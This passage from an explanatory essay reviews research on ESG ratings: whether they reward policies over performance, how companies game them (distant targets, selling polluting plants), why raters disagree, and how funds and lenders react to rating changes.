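| S&P | +0.55 | −0.03 |
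| Sustainalytics | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Companies with a policy or target on carbon emissions had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale, depending on the rater. Actual emissions had no detectable relation to ratings from MSCI, FTSE or Sustainalytics. At S&P, a company with 1% lower emissions had a rating 0.00021 points higher. At that rate, a company with half the emissions would be rated about 0.015 points higher, a tenth of the smallest difference associated with a policy or target.

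Part of this gap may come from the data. Researchers can record almost without error whether a policy exists, but figures on emissions and injuries are patchy, and random error in a measure makes its relation to other variables look weaker. That could explain why the study missed a small positive relation between performance and ratings, but it can hardly explain why aspirations matter so much.

It is also puzzling in theory that raters reward sustainability claims. If anyone can publish a claim for almost nothing, raters should learn almost nothing from it and stop rewarding it. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) explains that this prediction follows from a simple model of "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make. Perhaps raters keep rewarding policies because policies are easy to find and count.

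#### Distant targets

A company can also promise to cut emissions by a date so far off that different managers will be in charge when it arrives. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that in 2025 the share of companies with a public climate target was 84% in the S&P 500 but only 34% in the Russell 3000, a broader index with many smaller firms.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, found 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their target and another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. For example, when Finnair's target came due in 2020, the airline's financial statements did not mention it, and the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

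Announcing these targets had brought companies better media coverage and higher environmental scores. Neither dropped significantly when companies missed the targets, and the media covered only three of the 88 failures. A company could therefore raise its score by making a promise and keep the gain after breaking it. A small penalty might not have shown up in a sample of only 88 failures, but a large one seems unlikely if almost nobody knew that the company had failed.

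About 61% of the companies neither missed nor dropped their targets, but some of those targets may have been easy to meet. The pandemic cut travel and industrial output in 2020, which would have helped companies meet targets due that year.

#### Careful answers to raters

Many raters let companies comment before publication. Sustainalytics sends each company a draft report and asks for corrections and new information. Its head of research has said that some companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) looked for signs that such arguments raise scores, using monthly scores for 300 companies from 2009 to 2019. Sustainalytics calculated each company's overall score as a weighted sum of scores from 0 to 100 on dozens of criteria, and it changed the weights from time to time.

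When a criterion's weight rose, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. If companies were responding by improving their conduct, the scores should have risen months or years later. On average, the weight rose from 1.54% to 1.98% and the score from 46.2 to 47.2. Scores did not fall when weights fell. The regressions compared criteria within the same company and month, and controlled for changes in each criterion across all companies, such as a general trend towards more diverse boards.

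The rise was largest for criteria on "preparedness", many of which ask whether the company has a policy, for instance on human rights or money laundering. A company can draft such a policy in a few weeks, while reducing staff turnover takes much longer. The response also tended to be stronger at companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders or more of their sales in Europe, where customers and investors care more about ESG.

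Cornaggia and Cornaggia then checked whether the part of the score linked to the weights predicted better conduct. It did not predict fewer damaging news reports over the following year or lower toxic releases in the TRI over two years, apart from tiny reductions in chemicals that companies sent elsewhere for treatment or transfer.

These results fit the sceptics' view, but the average effect is very small. An extra point on a criterion with a weight of 2% adds 0.02 points to the overall score. The average may hide a few large jumps, since many criteria are close to yes-or-no and scores cluster at 0 and 100. But such a small average change would probably not show up in news reports or toxic releases even if it were genuine, so finding no effect there isn't strong evidence for the sceptics' view.

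Another, more innocent explanation is that Sustainalytics may examine a criterion more closely when it gives that criterion more weight. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that a change in measurement could push scores either way, and that the scores mostly went up. But if an analyst gives a zero after finding no policy, a more thorough search can find a policy the analyst had missed, and will rarely show that a known policy doesn't exist. Closer scrutiny would then mainly raise scores, especially on policies, which is the pattern in the data.

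Bloomberg Businessweek reviewed 155 MSCI upgrades and concluded that up to half of the companies had been upgraded because of changes in method, not because of anything they had done. An investor who took such an upgrade as a sign of better conduct would have been as wrong as if the company had gamed its score.

Because much environmental reporting is in prose, companies can also make what *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) calls "strategic language choices". Some go further and misstate their carbon emissions. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* cites research by Cohen and others that found this to be widespread among US public companies.

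#### Selling the dirtiest plants

A company can also improve its record, at greater expense, by selling its polluting plants. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines what happens to pollution when such plants are sold. A manuscript version covers 888 sales of polluting US plants between 2000 and 2020 and compares each plant's toxic releases before and after the sale with those of plants that companies kept. It uses Poisson regressions, which avoid the problem with zeros and logarithms that affects the KLD studies.

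Pollution changed no differently at the sold plants than at the others, even when each chemical was weighted by its toxicity. Neither the sellers nor the buyers cut pollution at their other plants, so the total stayed about the same. Yet the sellers' ESG ratings rose by about 0.22 standard deviations, and their environmental ratings by 0.27. Companies that sold non-polluting plants had no such gain.

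The buyers tended to be companies that outsiders watch less closely. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately owned, and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many already supplied the seller, bought from it or ran a joint venture with it, so the seller could keep using the plant's output without owning the plant.

It is less clear that ratings motivated the sales. Duchin and colleagues find that companies were almost twice as likely as usual to sell a polluting plant after bad publicity about their environmental record. Managers may have wanted to escape lawsuits, protesters or regulators, with the better rating a secondary benefit. The motive hardly matters to sceptics, because the rating rose even though the pollution continued.

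The finding also weakens the best evidence on the other side. Chatterji and Toffel found that emissions and penalties fell at companies that KLD rated poorly, but they added up emissions by company. Suppose a company owns three plants that emit 100, 40 and 10 tonnes, and sells the first. Its emissions drop from 150 tonnes to 50, even though the plant it sold pollutes as much as before. Chatterji and Toffel controlled for the number of plants, which helps but doesn't distinguish the sale of the dirtiest plant from the sale of an average one.

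Their penalty result has the same weakness. Duchin and colleagues found that after selling a polluting plant, a company's chance of facing an enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 7.4%. Nobody has shown that plant sales explain the KLD results. To check, researchers would have to repeat the analysis plant by plant and keep tracking plants after they were sold to new owners.

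### When a policy written for show starts to matter

Defenders of ratings can accept most of these findings and still think the sceptics are judging too early. A company that publishes a chemical safety policy to raise its score may have to appoint someone to run it. That person then asks for a budget and keeps records, and employees or campaigners can cite the policy when the company falls short of it. Similarly, rankings came to influence admissions and budgets at law schools, whether or not the deans believed in them. On this view, a rating based on policies identifies companies that are beginning to change.

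Bams and van der Kroft take this position, even though their data provide some of the best evidence that ratings follow promises. They tested whether companies' aspirations over the previous 15 years predicted their current performance, and found that aspirations from the most recent four years did. The link was stronger for green investment than for direct carbon emissions (0.19 standard deviations of performance per unit of aspiration, compared with 0.06), which makes sense if replacing a furnace takes longer than starting a new project. For business ethics, labour practices and privacy, they found little sign that promises led to better performance.

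Bams and van der Kroft also argue that the timing does not fit greenwashing. Companies raised their aspirations after sustainable investors had bought in, but empty promises would have been more useful before then. Companies in transition also obtained more patents after these investors arrived, including patents on climate technology, and a patent costs much more than a policy. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) found that sustainable investors favoured less sustainable companies and that improvement was limited in the short term. Bams and van der Kroft respond that the benefits take longer to appear.

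However, their own results don't show benefits growing with time. If a policy gradually binds a company, one from ten years ago should have done more good by now than one from last year. Instead, newer aspirations predicted performance best, and those more than four years old didn't predict it at all. Their explanation is that companies have only recently started to act on their promises. That is possible, but the pattern would look the same if companies wrote policies at about the time they were improving anyway, for instance because a new chief executive wanted both. The patent evidence has a similar weakness, since investors may be good at spotting companies that are about to innovate.

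The reply is therefore plausible but only partly supported. It is most convincing for green investment and least convincing for labour practices and business ethics, and a rater could reasonably give more credit for policies on green investment than for policies on the other two.

### Telling gaming from slow improvement

In the first year or two, a company that is gaming its score looks the same as one that is slowly improving, because both have a new policy, a higher score and unchanged emissions. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow companies for perhaps ten years after they adopt a policy and compare them with similar companies without one. If the policies change conduct, the gap in injuries or emissions between the two groups should widen over time, and if the policies are only for show, no gap should appear.

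The choice of what to count matters as much as the length of the study. The surgeon study found the harm because it included patients who never had an operation, and the study of plant sales found that pollution had continued because it followed the plants instead of the companies. An injury study would have to include contractors, because a company can improve its record by hiring outsiders for its most dangerous jobs. It also helps to check a similar item that the rating doesn't score. A company that is only preparing for the rating, such as an AI developer that trains its model for a known safety benchmark, has no reason to improve the unscored item.

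Researchers can also test whether companies maintain a practice after a rater drops the criterion that rewarded it. A company that inspected its warehouses only for the points has no reason to keep paying for inspections once they no longer earn any. If inspections continue and accidents keep falling, the improvement has lasted without that incentive. The rater no longer scores the practice, so researchers need accident records from another source.

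A rater could settle the dispute over Sustainalytics with an experiment. It would raise the weight of some criteria, tell a random half of the companies immediately and the rest a year later, and have its analysts score every company without knowing which ones had been told. If scores rose equally in both halves, the analysts were examining companies more closely. If scores rose only among the companies that had been told, those companies were responding, and the rater could check their accident and emissions records over the following years to see whether they had done more than write a policy.

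## The case that raters disagree too much to guide anyone

Some critics doubt that a company knows how to get a better rating, which optimists and sceptics about ratings both assume. A manager may find that one rater praises the company's safety record, another criticises it, and neither mentions the filter the company has just installed. If the company improves its conduct, one score may rise while the other stays the same or falls. Disagreement also makes ratings harder to game, because a policy that earns points from one rater may earn none from another.

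Disagreement also shrinks the reward for improving. In the earlier model of disclosure and conduct, a company for which a point is worth 8 improves its conduct by 2 units. If investors divide equally among five raters and only two of them notice better conduct, each unit of conduct is worth 3.2 to the company instead of 8, and the company improves by only 0.8 units. Investors may also trust all ratings less when they see raters contradict one another, which would shrink the reward further.

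### How far the raters disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six raters: KLD, MSCI, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global and Refinitiv. For each pair of raters they calculated a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among all six raters at once, was 0.55. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

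If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 will rank about 32% of company pairs in opposite orders. Two raters who scored at random would do so for 50% of pairs. Of the 924 companies, only 15 were in the top fifth of all six raters' scores, and only 23 were in the bottom fifth of all six. With perfect agreement, each group would have contained about 185.

Using 1990s data and converting letter grades to numbers, Berg and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.99 between credit ratings from different agencies. A correlation that high would put fewer than 5% of pairs in opposite orders. The comparison is a little unfair to ESG raters, because credit raters all estimate the chance of default from standardised accounts, while nobody has settled what good ESG performance is. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the big credit agencies gave top grades to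 many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. Still, a company that wants a better credit rating knows to pay down its debt, whichever agency rates it.

The raters agreed even less on narrower topics. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. Within the environmental scores, it was only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, so some of the disagreements must cancel out when raters combine their scores. Even on whether the same person serves as chief executive and chair, which is public record, the correlation was only 0.59. On lobbying, scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

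Chatterji, Durand, Levine and Touboul had already reported low agreement in 2016. They attributed this to raters choosing different things to measure and measuring the same things inconsistently. But Berg and colleagues point out that the 2016 study had only a small part of the data behind the ratings, so it could not show how much each cause contributed. This matters to investors because, if raters only differ in what they choose to measure, an investor can read the definitions and pick the rater with the right ones. Reading definitions does not help if two raters measure the same thing and reach different answers.

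### Splitting the gap between two ratings

Berg and colleagues obtained the 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, product safety and lobbying. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, then used a regression to estimate how much each category counted towards that rater's overall rating. A weighted sum of the category scores reproduced the ratings well, explaining between 79% of the variation (for MSCI) and 99% (for KLD).

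With scores and weights in hand, they could split the gap between any two ratings into three parts. Scope is the part that comes from categories only one of the raters covers. Measurement is the part that comes from different scores in the same category, and weight is the part that comes from counting the same category more or less heavily. For raters $a$ and $b$:

$$R_a - R_b = \underbrace{w_a^{ex} C_a^{ex} - w_b^{ex} C_b^{ex}}_{\text{scope}} + \underbrace{w^{*}(C_a - C_b)}_{\text{measurement}} + \underbrace{(w_a - w^{*})C_a - (w_b - w^{*})C_b}_{\text{weight}}$$

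$R$ is the overall rating, $C$ is a category score, and $w$ is that category's weight. Each product is summed over categories. Terms labeled $ex$ refer to categories that only one rater covers, and the other terms refer to categories that both cover. $w^{*}$ is a common set of weights, estimated from the two ratings together.

For example, suppose two raters score the same company out of 100.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
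|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Worker safety | 60 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | 70 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Taxes | – | – | 50 | 0.2 |
| Overall rating | 74 | | 50 | |

The gap is 24 points. Lobbying contributes 70 × 0.2 = 14 points to A's rating and taxes contribute 50 × 0.2 = 10 to B's, so scope accounts for 4 points of the gap. The measurement part uses the averages of the two raters' weights, 0.5 for emissions and 0.3 for safety. A's score is 20 points higher in both categories, so measurement accounts for 20 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.3 = 16 points, which would remain even if the raters agreed on what to count and how heavily. The other 4 points come from weight, because A puts more weight than B on emissions, where both raters score the company higher than on safety.

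Berg and colleagues illustrate the method with the mining company Barrick Gold. In 2014, Refinitiv rated it about half a standard deviation above average, and KLD rated it more than one standard deviation below. Measurement accounted for about 0.8 of the 1.6 standard deviations between the ratings, and scope and weight for about 0.4 each. The raters' disagreement over how Barrick paid its executives accounted for about a third of the total gap.

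To summarise all 924 companies, the study asks how much each part contributes to the variance of the gap, $\Delta$, across companies. The share of scope, for instance, is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{scope}}, \Delta)}{\text{Var}(\Delta)}$$

The three shares add up to 100%, and a share can be negative if one part tends to offset the others. The table gives the average and some of the more unusual pairs.

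| Pair of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |

KLD and MSCI had the same owner by 2014 and probably used similar data, which would explain why they rarely measured the same thing differently. MSCI differs from every other rater mainly in scope, because only MSCI also scores how relevant each issue is to a given company.

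The 56% depends partly on how broad the categories are. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. Berg and colleagues count this difference as measurement, but one could just as reasonably say that the raters are measuring different things. They acknowledge that all of the disagreement would be scope if only identical indicators shared a category. With a broader set of categories, from an accounting standards body, the measurement share rose to 60%. In a separate analysis based on regressions, scope was as important as measurement.

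Differences in the weights raters use explained little of their disagreement under every method. Getting raters to agree on priorities would therefore remove only 6% of the disagreement on average. An investor who bought the raw indicators and applied a single set of categories and weights could also remove the part that comes from differences in scope, but not the larger part that comes from measurement.

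### When a general impression colours every score

Some of the measurement problem comes from what Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. A rater who scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in the others too. The company and category being scored explain 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding each rater's general tendency to favour or mark down each company raises this to 62%. The extra 15 percentage points reflect each rater's own view of the company. They can't simply reflect that well-run companies do most things well, because all the raters should notice that.

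The study suggests two causes. An analyst who covers a company across all categories may let an overall impression of it influence each score. Some raters also refuse to give a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the matching question blank, however well it performs. A company that ignores questionnaires would then do badly on everything.

The second cause lets companies raise their scores easily by answering every question, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what else they should fix. If a rater's overall impression of a company drives the company's water score, spending heavily on wastewater treatment may change that score little. Ratings by expert panels, such as the AI Safety Index, could have a similar problem if each expert grades the same company in several domains.

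### Whether KLD's ratings tracked pollution

One rater could be right even when raters disagree. To find out, researchers have to compare a rating with evidence from outside it. In the working-paper version of *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2008) compared KLD's seven environmental concerns and seven environmental strengths with government data on toxic emissions, penalties and spills. Their sample was 588 US companies that KLD rated at some point between 1991 and 2003.

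KLD's concerns did help predict environmental penalties and spills. The average company received 1.06 environmental penalties a year, and one more KLD concern was associated with a rise to 1.23 two years later. The chance of a major spill rose from 14.0% to 16.6%. Part of this is persistence, since companies with bad records tend to keep them. Controlling for a company's earlier record reduced the figures to 1.15 penalties and 16.1%, so KLD's concerns still added information beyond the company's past record on that measure.

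KLD's strengths, taken together, had no detectable relationship with later emissions, penalties or spills. Companies that KLD praised for beneficial products had higher emissions and more penalties than others of similar size in the same industry. That may not be a mistake, because a dirty factory can make a green product and the study measured only harm. KLD's "pollution prevention" strength is harder to defend. Companies with that strength had slightly lower emissions and penalties, but the differences could have been due to chance.

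KLD also missed some of the worst polluters. Among the 32 companies in the top 3% for emissions per dollar of sales, it listed a concern about substantial emissions for only 53%. It flagged 81% of the top 3% by total emissions. Investors who wanted to avoid the largest polluters could therefore get some use from KLD, but those looking for companies that polluted heavily for their size would have missed many of them.

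The most damaging result for KLD is that its indicators barely improved forecasts of pollution. A company's size, industry and past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in its later emissions, and adding all 14 KLD indicators raised this to 83.2%. The emissions data were public, so investors could have looked them up and forecast pollution almost as well without KLD. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that KLD should have put more weight on past performance and replaced its yes-or-no indicators with finer scales.

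These results also affect how much to trust research that uses KLD. Many studies subtract a company's concerns from its strengths to get a single score, which gives a company with five of each the same score as a company with none. Chatterji and Toffel's study of newly rated companies is more reliable because its poor ratings depended on concerns, the half of KLD's system that had some connection with pollution.

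KLD may have done better on other subjects. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* found that KLD's ratings measured past performance and predicted future performance on diversity and corporate governance. A rater can evidently be useful on one topic and nearly useless on another, which is a reason to be wary of any single overall score.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

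*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that companies that disclosed more about ESG matters received more conflicting ratings. Disagreement about a company also tended to grow when it increased its disclosure. If raters disagreed because they lacked information, more disclosure should have reduced their disagreement. The 2019 working paper by Christensen and colleagues covers 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016, with ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (whose ratings later became Refinitiv's).

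A company might disclose more because raters already disagree about it and it wants to set the record straight. The study therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After disclosure became compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies grew relative to disagreement about other companies. Because the affected companies did not choose the timing, this is the best evidence that disclosure itself causes some of the disagreement.

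Christensen and colleagues argue that raters treat missing data in similar ways, either assuming the worst or using the industry average. Once a company publishes its injury rate, for example, each rater has to decide whether the figure is good, and they may decide differently.

Raters can disagree more even as their ratings become more accurate. Suppose a company's safety record deserves 60 out of 100, but the company discloses no injury figures, so two raters both give it 30. Then it publishes the figures. One rater sees how they compare with the industry average and gives the company 70, while the other sees that they are worse than last year's and gives it 40. The raters are now 30 points apart instead of 0, but both scores are closer to 60. An investor who judged raters only by how well they agree would prefer the earlier, less accurate scores.

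The authors also think that raters lack shared standards for environmental and social matters, whereas investors have debated good governance for decades. Their finding that the link between disclosure and disagreement comes mainly from environmental and social scores supports this view. But Berg and colleagues found that raters agreed least on governance. Shared standards may stop new disclosures from adding to the disagreement, but they have not produced agreement on governance.

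Disagreement among raters rose between 2004 and 2016, while disclosure was growing rapidly. More reporting alone seems unlikely to have reversed the trend since then, given what happened when reporting became compulsory. Rules on how to interpret the figures might do more.

Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed most about companies with the lowest average ratings, then about those with the highest, and least about those in the middle. This is a problem for the optimists, who expect the worst-rated companies to improve the most. If a company gets two terrible ratings and a decent one, its managers can believe the decent one, so the problem is less obvious to them than if all three were terrible.

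#### Scores that change afterwards

Even a single rater's scores can be unstable. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared different versions of Refinitiv's data and found widespread changes to companies' ESG scores for past years. Companies with higher scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data.

Revisions to old scores make it difficult for a company to learn from experience, even when the rater has a good reason for them, such as applying a new method consistently. A manager who looks up how the score changed after a safety programme began three years ago may find a change that nobody saw at the time. Researchers who study how companies react to ratings have the same problem, because companies could react only to the scores originally published.

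### Why disagreement may matter less than it seems

Low agreement is not always a fault. If one rater measures only pollution and another measures only the treatment of workers, their ratings might be unrelated yet both accurate, and an investor who bought both would learn more than from two raters who duplicated each other's work. In the economic model in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, society may be best off if raters specialise, but competition can push them all to cover everything, because a general rating is worth more on its own and so sells for more. Since specialised raters would disagree the most, the paper concludes that disagreement may be a poor measure of how well ratings serve society.

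This argument works well for differences in scope, and for differences in measurement when raters fill a broad category with different topics, but it can't explain why raters differ over who chairs a board. In the model, inaccurate ratings can also lead companies to put too little effort into improving, which gives the critics some support.

Investors can also average several ratings. If each rating contains a common signal plus independent errors, and the average correlation between raters is $\rho$, then the share of the variation in an average of $n$ ratings that reflects the signal is

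$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.54$, a single rating is 54% signal, an average of three is 78% and an average of six is 88%, so averaging six mediocre ratings could produce a fairly good measure.

Averaging ratings to cancel out errors assumes that the errors are independent. Berg and colleagues warn that the rater effect makes averaging problematic, because the disagreements are not random. If each rater favours different companies, averaging will still remove some of the bias, but it will remove none of the bias that all raters share, and there is good reason to think they share one. The four raters that Bams and van der Kroft studied all rewarded policies and targets over performance. In an essay for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Serafeim likewise writes that ESG metrics have mostly measured activities rather than outcomes. An average of six ratings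 that all reward policies would reliably measure policies rather than performance. This may be a worse problem than disagreement, since Bams and van der Kroft also conclude that investors who favour highly rated companies make their portfolios less sustainable overall.

Correlations between ratings also don't show how raters react when a company changes, which matters more to a manager. They only compare different companies at one moment. In the worked example, A rated the company 74 and B rated it 50. If the company cut its emissions and both raters raised its emissions score by 10 points, A's rating would rise by 6 points and B's by 4. The raters would still be far apart, but both would be rewarding the same improvement. Berg and colleagues rightly warn that a better score from one rater need not bring a better score from another, but the size of the gap between two ratings doesn't show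 how often that happens. A direct test would take companies that made a verifiable change, such as closing a coal plant, and count how many raters raised their scores.

Finally, a company doesn't need raters to agree if it cares about only one of them. Law schools reorganised their admissions and budgets around a single magazine's ranking. Many of the smaller companies that KLD began rating in 2001 and 2003 may have had no other ESG rating, which would help explain why the poorly rated ones appeared to respond. A large company today has several ratings, but if most of the funds that own its shares follow MSCI, its managers can study MSCI's method and ignore the rest. The company would then have a clear target, though meeting it might not benefit anyone else, and the disagreement would mainly be a problem for investors and researchers.

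## Whether investors and managers act on ESG ratings

US funds with an ESG mandate seem to follow MSCI and largely ignore its competitors. A downgrade from MSCI should lead some of them to sell, and economists' models predict two effects on the company. The selling lowers its share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money, so the company invests less and cleaner rivals outgrow it. Managers may also clean up the company to win investors back. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) looked for both effects.

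### Funds sell slowly and managers barely react

A 2023 version of the paper covers 3,665 listed US companies and 4,679 changes in their MSCI ratings between 2013 and 2020. It identifies ESG funds by searching fund names and strategy descriptions for words such as "green" and "sustain", then tests which of five ratings (MSCI, Moody's, Sustainalytics, ISS and S&P Global) best explains how much of each company these funds owned. Each rating, taken alone, was higher for companies in which ESG funds owned a larger share. When all five were included in one regression, only MSCI's rating was still related to ownership, and the other four added no explanatory power. Disagreement among raters may therefore weaken the pressure from US funds less than critics fear.

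To follow ownership before and after a rating change, they estimated:

$$y_{it} = \sum_{j} \beta_j\, u_{i,t-j} + \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, d_{i,t-j} + \mu_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the share of company $i$ that ESG funds own in month $t$. The term $u_{i,t-j}$ equals 1 if MSCI upgraded the company $j$ months earlier, and $d_{i,t-j}$ does the same for downgrades. The terms $\mu_i$ and $\theta_t$ absorb fixed differences between companies and between months. The index $j$ runs from 12 months before the rating change to 24 months after it. The baseline is the month just before the change, so $\gamma_{24}$ measures how far ownership has moved from that month two years after a downgrade. Ownership showed no trend in the year before a rating change, which makes it more plausible that the change caused what followed.

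The authors used similar methods for share prices, investment and companies' practices.

| Outcome | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by ESG funds, two years later | −13.1% | +17.1% |
| Abnormal stock return, first year | −2.37% | no clear effect |
| Largest abnormal return | −3.78% (19 months) | +2.62% (22 months) |
| Capital expenditure, over two years | no clear effect | no clear effect |
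| Environmental practices | no improvement | no clear change |
| Social practices | worse, continuing an earlier decline | no clear change |
| Governance practices | better | worse |

The fall in fund ownership after a downgrade took seven months to become detectable, and it was not detectably larger when the score had dropped further. Fund managers who had learned something new about a company's profits would have sold quickly, and sold more after a bigger drop. Nor did it matter whether the company's own practices had changed much; MSCI can also change a rating because competitors improved or because it now gives an issue more weight. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel conclude that most funds are complying with mandates, such as a minimum average rating, that allow them several months to adjust.

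This gives companies more incentive to cross into a higher band than to improve within one. MSCI divides its ten-point scale into seven equal bands, each about 1.4 points wide. A company a tenth of a point below the next band can attract ESG funds with one new policy, while a company at the bottom of the same band might make large improvements and attract none.

The amounts of money are also small. ESG funds owned about 0.06% of the average company before a downgrade. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $5.9 million of shares, and a 13.1% cut means selling about $770,000 of them over two years. An abnormal return of −2.37% for the same company is a loss of $237 million. Such small sales are unlikely to have caused such a large loss. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel acknowledge that they can't tell whether the funds' trades moved the price, and that other investors may be reacting too.

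The ratings may also reflect real news about the company, in which case part of the fall in price would have happened without any rating. *Environmental ratings and stock returns* (2026) found that returns followed changes in climate ratings, and that changes in carbon ratings predicted later changes in companies' emissions.

A loss of 2.37% over a year ought to interest a chief executive, whatever its cause, but managers could easily fail to notice it, let alone connect it to MSCI. It comes to about 0.2% a month, and monthly returns in the sample had a standard deviation of almost 10%. This may be one reason why companies do not change their conduct in response to the loss.

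Governance appears to be the exception. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel suggest that governance reforms are cheap and uncontroversial, which fits the sceptics' view that companies pick the easiest way to recover points. I would be cautious even about this exception, because MSCI produces the governance measure and uses it in the rating.

 

Upgrades also tend to come when the governance score is unusually high, and downgrades after it has fallen for a year. Scores returning to their usual levels would produce the same pattern even if managers did not respond to the rating changes.

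Retail investors add little pressure on companies. *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?* (Janssen and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 2,025 of them in Germany. About two in three said they owned sustainable equity funds, but only 6% actively used ESG ratings in their decisions. In the survey's choice experiment, people put less money into sustainable funds when raters disagreed about them, so disagreement does hurt companies somewhat with these investors.

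### Lenders and the cost of capital

Lenders have more influence over many companies than shareholders do, because a company has to go back to them whenever its loans fall due. In *Do debt investors care about ESG ratings?*, Fabisik, Ryf and colleagues studied how lenders responded when Refinitiv changed the way it calculated its ESG scores in April 2020. The change lowered about 87% of the scores, though the companies had done nothing new.

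The 2023 version of the study follows 394 loans to 246 US companies from December 2019 to June 2020. These loans trade among investors, so they have daily prices. The study counts a company as downgraded unless its score was among the 25% that fared best under the new method. It compares loan spreads, meaning the yield above that of a risk-free loan, in the same month between companies in the same industry and broad credit category.

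Spreads on downgraded companies' loans rose by about 10% relative to other companies' loans. The average spread was 4%, so the rise was about 0.4 percentage points, which adds about $2 million a year in interest on a new $500 million loan. The companies' estimated risk of default did not change, which suggests that investors were reacting to the score itself. The effect was stronger for small companies and those short of finance.

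The gap was also brief, peaking at 17.5% of the average spread after two months and no longer detectable by the fifth. A company whose loans recovered within half a year would have little reason to rebuild a plant. Refinitiv also made its change just as the pandemic hit, which makes the effect of the change hard to separate from the pandemic's. Fabisik and colleagues controlled for market volatility and for the industries the pandemic hurt most, but the comparison group had only about 40 companies, and a few of them doing unusually well could have affected the result.

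The price at which a loan trades doesn't change what the company pays on it, but a 2024 version of the paper finds that the downgrades also affected new loans. It uses method changes at two raters and estimates that spreads rose by 25%. An early summary by Steffen, a co-author, had put the rise at 12.5%. All three estimates are in the same direction, but their size depends on the sample and design.

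Other studies of credit found links in the same direction. *ESG Ratings, ESG News Sentiment and Firm Credit Risk Perception* (Wang, Silaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that insurance against a company's default became more expensive after ESG downgrades, while upgrades had little effect. The response was weaker where raters disagreed more. *Do Banks Price ESG Performance?* (Sohel, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) found that companies with higher scores paid lower spreads on loans from 2010 to 2023, although good management might explain both the scores and the spreads.

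#### Companies on either side of a line

*The Power of ESG Labels* (Davani 2024) deals with that problem by comparing companies with nearly identical scores on either side of a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. MSCI calls a company a "Leader" if it scores above 7.143 out of 10, a "Laggard" if it scores below 2.857, and "Average" in between. Companies at 7.1 and 7.2 have much the same record but different labels. If companies can't control exactly which side of the cutoff they fall on, a sudden jump in ownership there must come from the label or from the letter rating, which changes at the same point. MSCI adjusts scores for how competitors perform, which makes it hard for a company to aim for a precise score.

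The sample has 13,268 yearly observations of US companies from 2011 to 2019. ESG investors owned about 6 percentage points more of companies just above the cutoff for Leader than of companies just below it. Judging by what they told investors on conference calls, managers of these Leaders also thought their cost of capital was 0.34 to 0.56 percentage points lower. But they demanded the same return from new projects as managers of Average companies, so the label gave them no obvious reason to invest more. That fits the finding that MSCI upgrades did not raise capital expenditure.

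The pattern reversed at the cutoff between Average and Laggard. ESG investors owned about 6 points more of the Laggards than of similar Average companies, and the Laggards' managers thought their capital was cheaper. Davani argues that some investors buy badly rated companies to improve them and profit from the later upgrade. If so, a poor rating could help by attracting owners who push for change, even as it leads other funds to sell.

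The result at the lower line is harder to trust than the one at the upper line. It disappeared when Davani identified ESG investors by words in their names. In a separate analysis over time, ESG investors reduced their holdings after a company fell from Average to Laggard, which seems inconsistent with a preference for Laggards. The main definition of an ESG investor is also very broad. It covers the fifth of institutions whose holdings have the highest average MSCI scores. These institutions own 59% of the average company in the sample, and many are probably ordinary large investors. The label had no effect at either line on the cost of capital implied by share prices and profit forecasts.

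### When companies don't want a good rating

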